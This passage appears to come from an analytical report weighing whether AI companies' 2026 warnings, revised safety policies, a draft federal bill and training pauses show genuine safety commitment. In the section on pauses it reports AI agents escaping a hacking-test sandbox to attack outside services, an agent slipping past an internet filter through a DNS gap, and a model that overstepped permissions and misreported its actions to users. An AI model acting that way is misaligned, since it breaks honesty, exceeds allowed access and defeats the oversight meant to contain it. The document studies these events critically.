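A one-in-eight chance of three matches is mildly suspicious, but the true chance is probably higher, because critics looking for a pattern name the launches that fit it. Anthropic also mentions Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in its October notice about access, and neither is among the eight launches. Two more launches in the empty stretches of the calendar would raise the share of days covered to 70% and the chance of three matches to about one in three.

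The result also depends on which warnings are counted. In early May Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said there was about a 60% chance that AI would be able to improve itself without people by the end of 2028. Fudan University counts this statement as part of the same campaign, but he made it at least two weeks before the nearest of the eight events. With it included, three of the four warnings match an event, and chance alone would produce at least three matches nearly a third of the time.

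This calculation is rough because it uses only a handful of dates and a window chosen after the fact. Even if warnings clearly coincided with launches more often than chance would predict, that would not prove that any company acted in bad faith, because warnings and launches share causes. A company learns what a model can do by testing it, and it tests most heavily just before a launch. Securities law also requires a company to describe its risks to investors before it lists, so the October prospectus had to contain warnings regardless of what Anthropic believed.

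The June report is harder to explain this way, since no law or test result required it to appear three days after the filing. But a sincere company that wanted to be heard would also choose a week when people were paying attention.

### What a company that meant it would do

The timing of a warning is weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety, and its other actions are better evidence. A company that wants only publicity will hold back things that don't bring in sales. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about the November 2026 delay, which affected a training run that no customer could see and came just after the release of Fable 5.2. The complaint is much weaker against the Mythos decision, because in April Anthropic withheld its best model from most of its customers.

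A company that meant its warning would also state in advance what would end the restriction, and let someone else judge whether that had happened. Anthropic said in general terms that wider access depended on new safeguards, but it did not let anyone else judge whether that condition had been met. OpenAI promised in February 2019 only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

A company can seek publicity in good faith. If Anthropic had told the affected software makers in private and issued no press release, it would have looked less like marketing, but hospitals and banks outside the programme would have had no reason to hurry their repairs. The content of an announcement is better evidence of the company's motives than the amount of attention it attracts. Details about what kinds of attack to expect, and how soon, help a hospital prepare, while a table showing that the model beats its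 rivals at coding does not.

A company that wanted the public to understand the danger, not just be impressed by it, would also publish unflattering warnings, as OpenAI did about monitoring Astra. It would correct coverage that exaggerated the danger, so an observer could look for cases where a company asked a newspaper to make its model sound less frightening.

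## What do changes in written policies and lobbying positions show?

Companies also state their intentions in texts that outsiders can compare line by line, such as safety frameworks and the draft laws they give legislators. A revised framework usually comes with an announcement written by the company, so readers who want to know what changed have to compare the old text with the new.

Four parts of a commitment are worth comparing between versions: the event that triggers it, the action the company must then take, who judges whether the event has happened, and the exceptions that excuse the company from acting. However the company describes the change, a rewrite weakens the commitment if it makes the trigger rarer, requires a milder action, gives the judgment to someone more favorable to the company, or broadens the exceptions.

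Suppose Alder, the invented company, promises, "If an outside panel finds that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, we will not release it until we have fixed the fault." Alder could greatly weaken this promise with one small edit. It could change "substantial" to "decisive", "will not release it" to "will review its release", or "an outside panel" to "our chief executive", or it could add "unless a competitor has released a similar model". After any of these edits, Alder would still have a policy on biological weapons and could truthfully announce an update based on experience.

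Some weakening is justified, because a company may have chosen a bad trigger or promised something useless. Comparing the old and new policies shows only whether the promise became stronger or weaker.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and replaced most of it on 24 February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, with version 3.0 (2026).

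| Part | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a listed capability, or Anthropic cannot show that it falls short | For a delay: a "highly capable" model, plus clear evidence that Anthropic leads or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful |
| Action | Stronger safeguards; failing that, interim measures, withdrawing the model or pausing training | Delay in those two situations; otherwise keep existing safeguards, publish goals and report on risks |
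| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board before going ahead | The same two people, who inform the board after approving; the board must approve if the case rests on rivals' risks |
| Exits | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent ones, but must admit the overall danger and press the government to act | The duty to delay as leader ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead; the published goals are not binding |

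The new trigger is much harder to reach. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 2.2 also had an earlier threshold, which Anthropic dropped, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

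The two versions differ most when Anthropic cannot tell how advanced or how careful its rivals are. Suppose it is in that position and has nearly finished a model that passes the threshold, but its safeguards are not ready. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to stop unless it was prepared to declare that a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, it may continue, because it promised to delay only when it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic expects to lack that evidence in many cases. The leading models of November 2026 were so close that clear evidence of a lead would have been hard to find.

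Anthropic's board now hears of ordinary decisions later than before, but it can veto the most worrying kind, in which Anthropic argues that its model adds little to dangers others have already created. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, has the same veto. Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

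Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards in place, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025 and has promised to maintain whatever its rivals do. It gave up a promise about the next level, ASL-4, which it had never defined in detail.

Some earlier revisions had weakened the policy but drew much less attention. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended this exception to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The change log for that version, which describes "the most notable changes", omits this one. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3 and narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models' weights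 from sophisticated insiders. Its reason, that terrorists were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the month the company had to meet it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected capability thresholds to be clear but had found them ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company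 to reach. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

These reasons stem from the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The point about ambiguity is weaker than it looks because version 2.2 already had a rule for doubtful cases. According to the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company could not demonstrate that a model fell short of a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it. Doubt made it harder to persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real, but Anthropic still knew what it had promised to do. If a safeguard is impossible to build, that doesn't count against a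 promise to pause either, since a company makes such a promise for the case in which the safeguard isn't ready.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, relay a better argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to accept enormous costs or stop, so the company had a reason not to declare it. If it hadn't, the public would have been falsely reassured. Any promise has this defect when whoever makes it also judges whether its conditions are met. But Anthropic could have fixed this by changing who decides, for instance by letting an outside body rule on thresholds. Instead, it removed the action that crossing a threshold would have required.

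Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a company which believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had. They also list promises Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its published safety goals or requiring a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

The wording of those goals greatly affects how well they test Anthropic's commitment. One of the first was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Within six weeks Anthropic reported that it had met this goal by launching the projects. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

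### Less committed, or more candid?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In an online discussion, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

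The kinder reading is that Anthropic would never have paused for long while its rivals carried on, and has now admitted it. Williams and Freund came to a similar view after a negative first reaction. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the exit in version 2.2 made every safeguard conditional in principle. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exit once the promise required a pause. Williams and Freund thought it better that Anthropic dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks.

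Version 3.0 is the more candid policy, but its announcement left out the main change. The announcement describes the separation of company plans from industry recommendations, the new goals and the new reports, and does not contain the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

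Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the same day, according to hugobowne's account of the system card, that Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. No public evidence shows that the two events were connected, or that Mythos would have forced a pause under the old text. But the company knew far more than its readers about how soon keeping the old promise might become a burden.

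The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. A promise that a company will probably break can still restrain it, because breaking it is embarrassing. To use the exit in version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to announce that AI, including its own models, had become dangerous and that it was going ahead anyway. Under version 3.0 it can make a similar admission in one of its regular risk reports, which Williams and Freund expect to attract much less attention. Observers should therefore expect the policy to restrain Anthropic less than before. They should also give the company less credit for the years when the promise stood, since it now thinks making the promise was unwise.

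These changes in policy and lobbying don't establish what Anthropic will do in a particular case. It dropped its promise to pause, but still delayed a training run nine months later.

### How other companies word their promises

OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's version 2.2 had no such minimum. In both cases, the company that would benefit from the exception decides whether to use it.

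Google DeepMind's third Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The two companies moved in opposite directions on much the same danger, so a reader can't assume that every revision in the period was a retreat. Still, outside reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

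METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of these documents and covers twelve companies. METR has a stake in the subject because it proposed this type of policy in 2023. It published the comparison two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the figures for Anthropic describe version 2.2.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
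| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

All twelve companies reserved the right to change their policies, and four, including Amazon and xAI, set no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Fewer companies make the promises that would restrict them more. The other eight companies' policies also differ a good deal, and METR warns that this is true of the policies in general.

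The excerpts that METR collected also show how much room the triggers leave for interpretation. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, and Microsoft's involved "meaningful uplift". None of these definitions contains a number, so two teams could run the same experiment, find that novices with the model completed 30% more of the steps, and disagree about whether that was meaningful.

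The baseline a policy uses for comparison matters as much as the wording of its threshold. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so its threshold does not change as other models improve. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor's model already gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own enables nothing unique. On that reading, the policy already lets Meta avoid its thresholds without announcing that it is doing so. xAI took a simpler approach and described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

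Law can make some of this wording enforceable. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet this requirement, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Zvi Mowshowitz takes as proof that a company will write one text for the law and another "for real". Because the documents are separate, Anthropic can also revise its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, without changing the compliance framework.

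### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Companies also influence the rules that will apply to them, often in private. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Anthropic confirmed the report the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The same four parts apply to a bill, with the government in place of the company. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays the terms from Politico. The trigger would be a foreseeable and imminent danger that a model would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or severely injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. The action would be a suspension, which the Commerce Department would have to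 ask a federal judge in Washington to order. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own authority. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, found further limits in the text. The commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally, and the government would have to prove that no milder measure would work. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its whole case again. Wiblin was unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

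The draft bill would require the government to show that a model was dangerous, whereas Anthropic had accepted in version 2.2 that it had to show its own models were safe enough. The bill also falls short of Anthropic's recommendation in version 3.0 that third parties determine whether each developer's argument for safety is adequate, because its evaluators could report a danger but could not withhold approval.

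The bill would also have overridden state rules on the same subjects, which Business Today lists as public disclosure of risks, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents. Wiblin believes this would have undone most of the leading AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft contained its own requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but states could not have set stricter ones.

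Another clause listed the power of states to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text did not connect that clause to the part that overrode state law, so states would have kept the power under that draft. Wiblin finds it hard to see why the clause was there unless someone meant to take the power away.

Anthropic's statements on state AI regulation each left room for pre-emption in exchange for a good federal law, so the draft contradicts them only if it was a weak law. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had lobbied in May 2025 against a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI. The following month, Amodei argued publicly that a ten-year ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push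 to stop states*. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company backed the state's law in September 2025 but said it would prefer federal rules. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer, mainly because Anthropic's draft gave officials little power to write rules or to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought the draft was better on some points, such as auditors' access to information. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement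 against itself than of a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

Anthropic had reason for that fear, because four months after the Pentagon dispute, the administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock and Wiblin both accept that such a company might not want to give officials broad discretion. But a company that distrusts the federal government has a reason to leave power with the states, and the draft took power from them. Wiblin points out that Anthropic could have let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

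Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that pre-emption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the company would revise the wording. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He called the draft a text for discussion that left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and said some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left states unconstrained. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for. A negotiator who expects to be bargained down has reason to ask for more than the minimum at first, so a modest opening text is informative. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better,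 and blamed communication.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He added that obeying such a law should not shield a company from lawsuits. This was already Anthropic's position, since Cimino had said that the draft preserved liability under state common law. But Amodei's position on state regulation had changed considerably from the draft of six weeks earlier.

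The leak may have changed the company's position, or only forced it to correct a text that had never matched its views. Either way, the private draft is stronger evidence than an essay of what Anthropic would have accepted, because it went to people who could have made it law. The essay makes it more embarrassing for Anthropic to return to the old wording, but leaves unclear whether the exceptions to "most areas" include a state's power to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic would have to clarify that in the text of a revised bill.

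## What did the pauses and cancelled releases of 2026 show?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed work on their own models and gave safety as the reason. A company can lose far more by pausing than by publishing a policy or an essay, so these decisions may be better evidence of commitment. The strength of that evidence depends on whether an incident had left the company little choice, what the company gave up, whether its products kept shipping, and whether outsiders could confirm its account.

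The pauses began after agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the closed environment of a hacking test called ExploitGym in mid-July and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests. More than 1,000 technology employees then petitioned the American government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Pausing before that summer meant giving up time to prevent something that had never happened, but a company that carried on afterwards risked a second break-in while its own staff and the authorities were watching.

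### What stopped and what continued

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. The tasks take place in "environments", simulated settings such as a mock computer network. A capable model may find a way out of these settings.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Stated reason | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who could verify it |
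|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Company staff |
| August | Anthropic | Better alignment and security | Higher-risk training environments; external hacking tests | Other training | Several weeks | Company staff |
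| September | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Not disclosed | Company staff |
| September | OpenAI | Deception and overstepping in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on its base model | Permanent for that version | Anyone could see that it never shipped; staff saw the tests |
| November | Anthropic | Better security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Company staff |
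| From November | Anthropic | Time to study new models | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | Safety and security research | 14 days per model | Company staff |

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the company's two-week pause. The pause had already ended, so nobody outside the company could have observed it. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and the company restarted it ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

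Some news reports made these measures sound broader than they were. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that the company had paused "much of its model development". The Straits Times reported that the run on hold would produce Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. But OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. The longest hold therefore delayed a later product, although the two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training.

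Anthropic announced its August measures on the 31st, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Seventeen days earlier, it had argued in its 186-page report that it didn't need to pause. Both positions can be right if the environments were the main danger, but the company had evidently become less confident in some part of its training.

OpenAI's September pause began with a small incident on the 20th, when an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot. A filter blocked the direct request, but the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It tested the connection with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top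 AI Models*. OpenAI's automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the agent by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff should stop the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed.

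OpenAI ended the affected run and paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for other gaps. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to a different discovery, that agents had probed government sites, and counted it as the second pause in three months.

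Within days, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Zvi, that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not among those affected by the training pause.

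### Which pauses did the companies choose?

OpenAI had little choice about stopping some of its work in July. Any company whose agents had just hacked other firms would have repaired its test environment before continuing, if only to avoid another scandal, so the repair is little evidence of a commitment to safety.

Measures that went beyond the repair are more informative. OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. A written policy therefore changed the model's schedule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing its own model's progress over hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay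 the release.

The September incident did far less harm than the break-in, and OpenAI's response went well beyond what that harm called for. The company had written a safety case for the run, a structured argument, based on evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The safety case was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the incident, OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. A company that cared only about appearances could have closed the gap and continued, particularly since the scoring system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. OpenAI didn't disclose how far training had got, so outsiders can't tell how much work it abandoned.

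The same incident counts against the quality of OpenAI's earlier fixes, though not necessarily against its willingness to pause. The company had used the summer pause to strengthen the barriers between its training environments and the internet, but an agent got through them within weeks of the restart. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) wrote for Fortune that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had "proved insufficient".

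OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own testers found faults, without a public incident forcing it to, and publicised the decision. Altman then played down the decision on CNBC, treating it as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. That explanation makes the cancellation weaker evidence of commitment to safety. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports what it did, so a company interested only in sales might also have dropped the model. However, customers might have taken months to notice faults that testers were looking for, and OpenAI could have sold the model in the meantime.

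Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a voluntary pause, if Amodei's account is accurate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for the next generation of models than it then had. The company still acted under pressure, after a summer of break-ins and two pauses at its closest rival.

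### What did the pauses cost?

Neither company has published an estimate of the sales it lost. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted.

In its August post, OpenAI is more specific about a measure that continues after the pause. It now uses additional models to watch for signs that a model in training or testing is trying to break out or steal data. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, so 1,000 chips running the monitored models would require about 200 more to watch them. OpenAI could otherwise use that computing for training or for customers.

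A paused training run need not waste any chips, because the company can use them to serve customers or train something else. It mainly loses time, and the value of that time depends on how fast the field is moving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week halt in all progress would set Anthropic back as much as a twelve-week halt would have in 2025. METR's range, according to Tech Trenches, was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, which would make the equivalent about 8 to 18 weeks.

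The real loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that this research would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

Anthropic's lead also depends on what its rivals were doing. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time that autumn because of its own safety problems. If both leading companies lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other. But Anthropic's delay gave Google time to catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and says that the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

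Anthropic could also make up the six weeks later by shortening its testing. For example, if it had planned to start pretraining in mid-November and test the finished model for eight weeks, it could start in January, test for two weeks and still launch on the original date. Security during training would be better, but testing would be much worse, and Anthropic would lose no sales from the delay. The test dates in that model's system card would show whether this had happened.

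The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra probably delayed OpenAI's next upgrade by weeks rather than months. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by 19 November. Customers waited three to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the original date in October. Zvi, who welcomed the cancellation, noted that GPT-6 Astra was not yet a month old and that OpenAI could skip a version without much harm.

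### What does the 14-day rule change?

Anthropic uses its models to help develop their successors. Amodei fears this could lead to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. The 14-day wait announced in November applies only to the use of each new frontier model in capability research. If Anthropic judges the model safe for internal use, it may use the model for safety and security research during the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle from speeding up out of control and give people time to study each new model.

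Researchers can go on using the previous model during the two weeks, so the rule doesn't stop capability research. Anthropic loses only the extra help the new model would have given. It loses less if the model would have spent part of the 14 days in tests anyway. For example, if those tests normally take ten days, the rule adds a delay of four days.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If new frontier models finished training at that rate, the rule would keep the latest one out of capability research for 14 of every 48 days, or 29% of the time. At that rate, under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, a successor would be ready before the wait was over, so no model could contribute to capability research while it was the company's newest. In practice, the longer wait would also slow the arrival of successors, and the law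 would cover only models with substantially greater abilities, but Anthropic's experiment is still far from the rule it recommends.

Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. A new model that finds errors in training software can make training both safer and faster. Anthropic itself decides whether to classify such work as safety or capability research.

### Why did products keep shipping?

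OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within days of restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that month, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by the day of the listing. Pointing to Anthropic's releases, Tech Trenches complained that the company had delayed only a training run no customer could see.

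The November releases are consistent with the delay, because a company pretrains a model months before selling it and the models released that month had mostly been through pretraining long before. Stopping pretraining in November would leave a gap in Anthropic's products in 2027, when the next model would have been ready. The releases are a stronger objection to the claim that the delay made the public safer at once, since it didn't affect the models already on sale.

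Even a company that cared about safety would find this kind of delay attractive, because the sacrifice comes later. In November, Anthropic could announce a delay while still selling its newest model. Outsiders will have to wait for the next generation of Claude to see whether the sacrifice was real.

A hold on releases affects sales sooner, but accounts differ on what the one in Amodei's November essay covered. Freedom Bunker describes a hold on new frontier releases generally, while Tech Trenches describes one on "some newer models". Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks before the essay, so either the hold began later or it didn't apply to that model. Fable 5.2 also wasn't obviously the product of extra caution. In *AI #194*, Zvi found some aspects of it "underbaked" and thought it relatively vulnerable to certain kinds of errors.

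After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi proposed a more direct way for Anthropic to give up part of its lead, by releasing no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until about the end of the year. He made exceptions in case OpenAI upgraded its own model or another company caught up with Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 six weeks later. It had never agreed to the proposal, so it broke no promise, and Google's new models may have caught up with Opus 5.5 by then. But the release does show that Anthropic was not willing to match OpenAI's restraint for long.

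### Could anyone outside confirm the delay?

As Tech Trenches objected, outsiders never saw Anthropic's original date, and they will not see pretraining begin either. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. OpenAI set more precise conditions for ending its September pause. It named the gap it had to close and the tests it had to run, but it also judged for itself whether it had met them.

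Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes raised the more specific suspicion that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for their later stages of training anyway. The company would then have described an ordinary gap between two training runs as a pause. Amodei's wording leaves some room for this as a second reason, since he wrote that Anthropic delayed the run "primarily" to improve security and alignment.

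Jacob Young replied in the same discussion that an employee would expose the company if it used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that the delay was wholly invented, because many employees would have known the original schedule. But if Anthropic delayed for both safety and scheduling reasons, an employee would have no lie to expose.

RogerDearnaley argued in Anthropic's defence that it had made other sacrifices at the same time, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. UA.News adds that the company had begun training sensitive models on isolated computers and had dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. These steps make it more likely that Anthropic used the time as it said. They don't establish when it would otherwise have started pretraining, and the count of weaknesses doesn't measure how serious they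 were.

Outside evaluators could establish that, and both companies have agreed to let some in. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October described the delay as a recent decision, so METR was probably there when the company made it. But METR was there to study how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and it finished before the month when pretraining was originally due to start. Its visit shows that this kind of check is possible, but does not confirm the delay.

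After Anthropic's August pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. A company could provide this without publishing its plans by giving an evaluator its training schedule and the conditions for starting each run in advance. The evaluator could later report whether a date had moved and why. To check the 14-day rule, the evaluator would need records of which research jobs had used the new model. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking such records.

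According to Axios, Helen Toner commented on OpenAI's August pause that pacing means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Her comment suggests that pauses shouldn't be judged only by their length, since a two-week pause in which a company meets the standard is better than a six-week pause in which it doesn't. But outsiders can use this test only if they know the standard and can see the results.

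### What have the companies now promised?

Amodei's two essays on pacing contain many more proposals than commitments. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September and proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he said pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of its internal risk teams, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

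Companies could not carry out the other two steps alone, since some forms of coordination would need government support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Amodei had written that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. The six weeks Anthropic gave up in November were about a ninth of a year and slowed only one company.

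The second essay added the delay, the promise to extend it if necessary and the trial of the 14-day rule. In a passage quoted by WPXI, Amodei also made a much larger promise in passing, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely. He did not name a test result that would change that belief or anyone outside the company who could decide. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause had at least listed the AI abilities that would trigger a pause.

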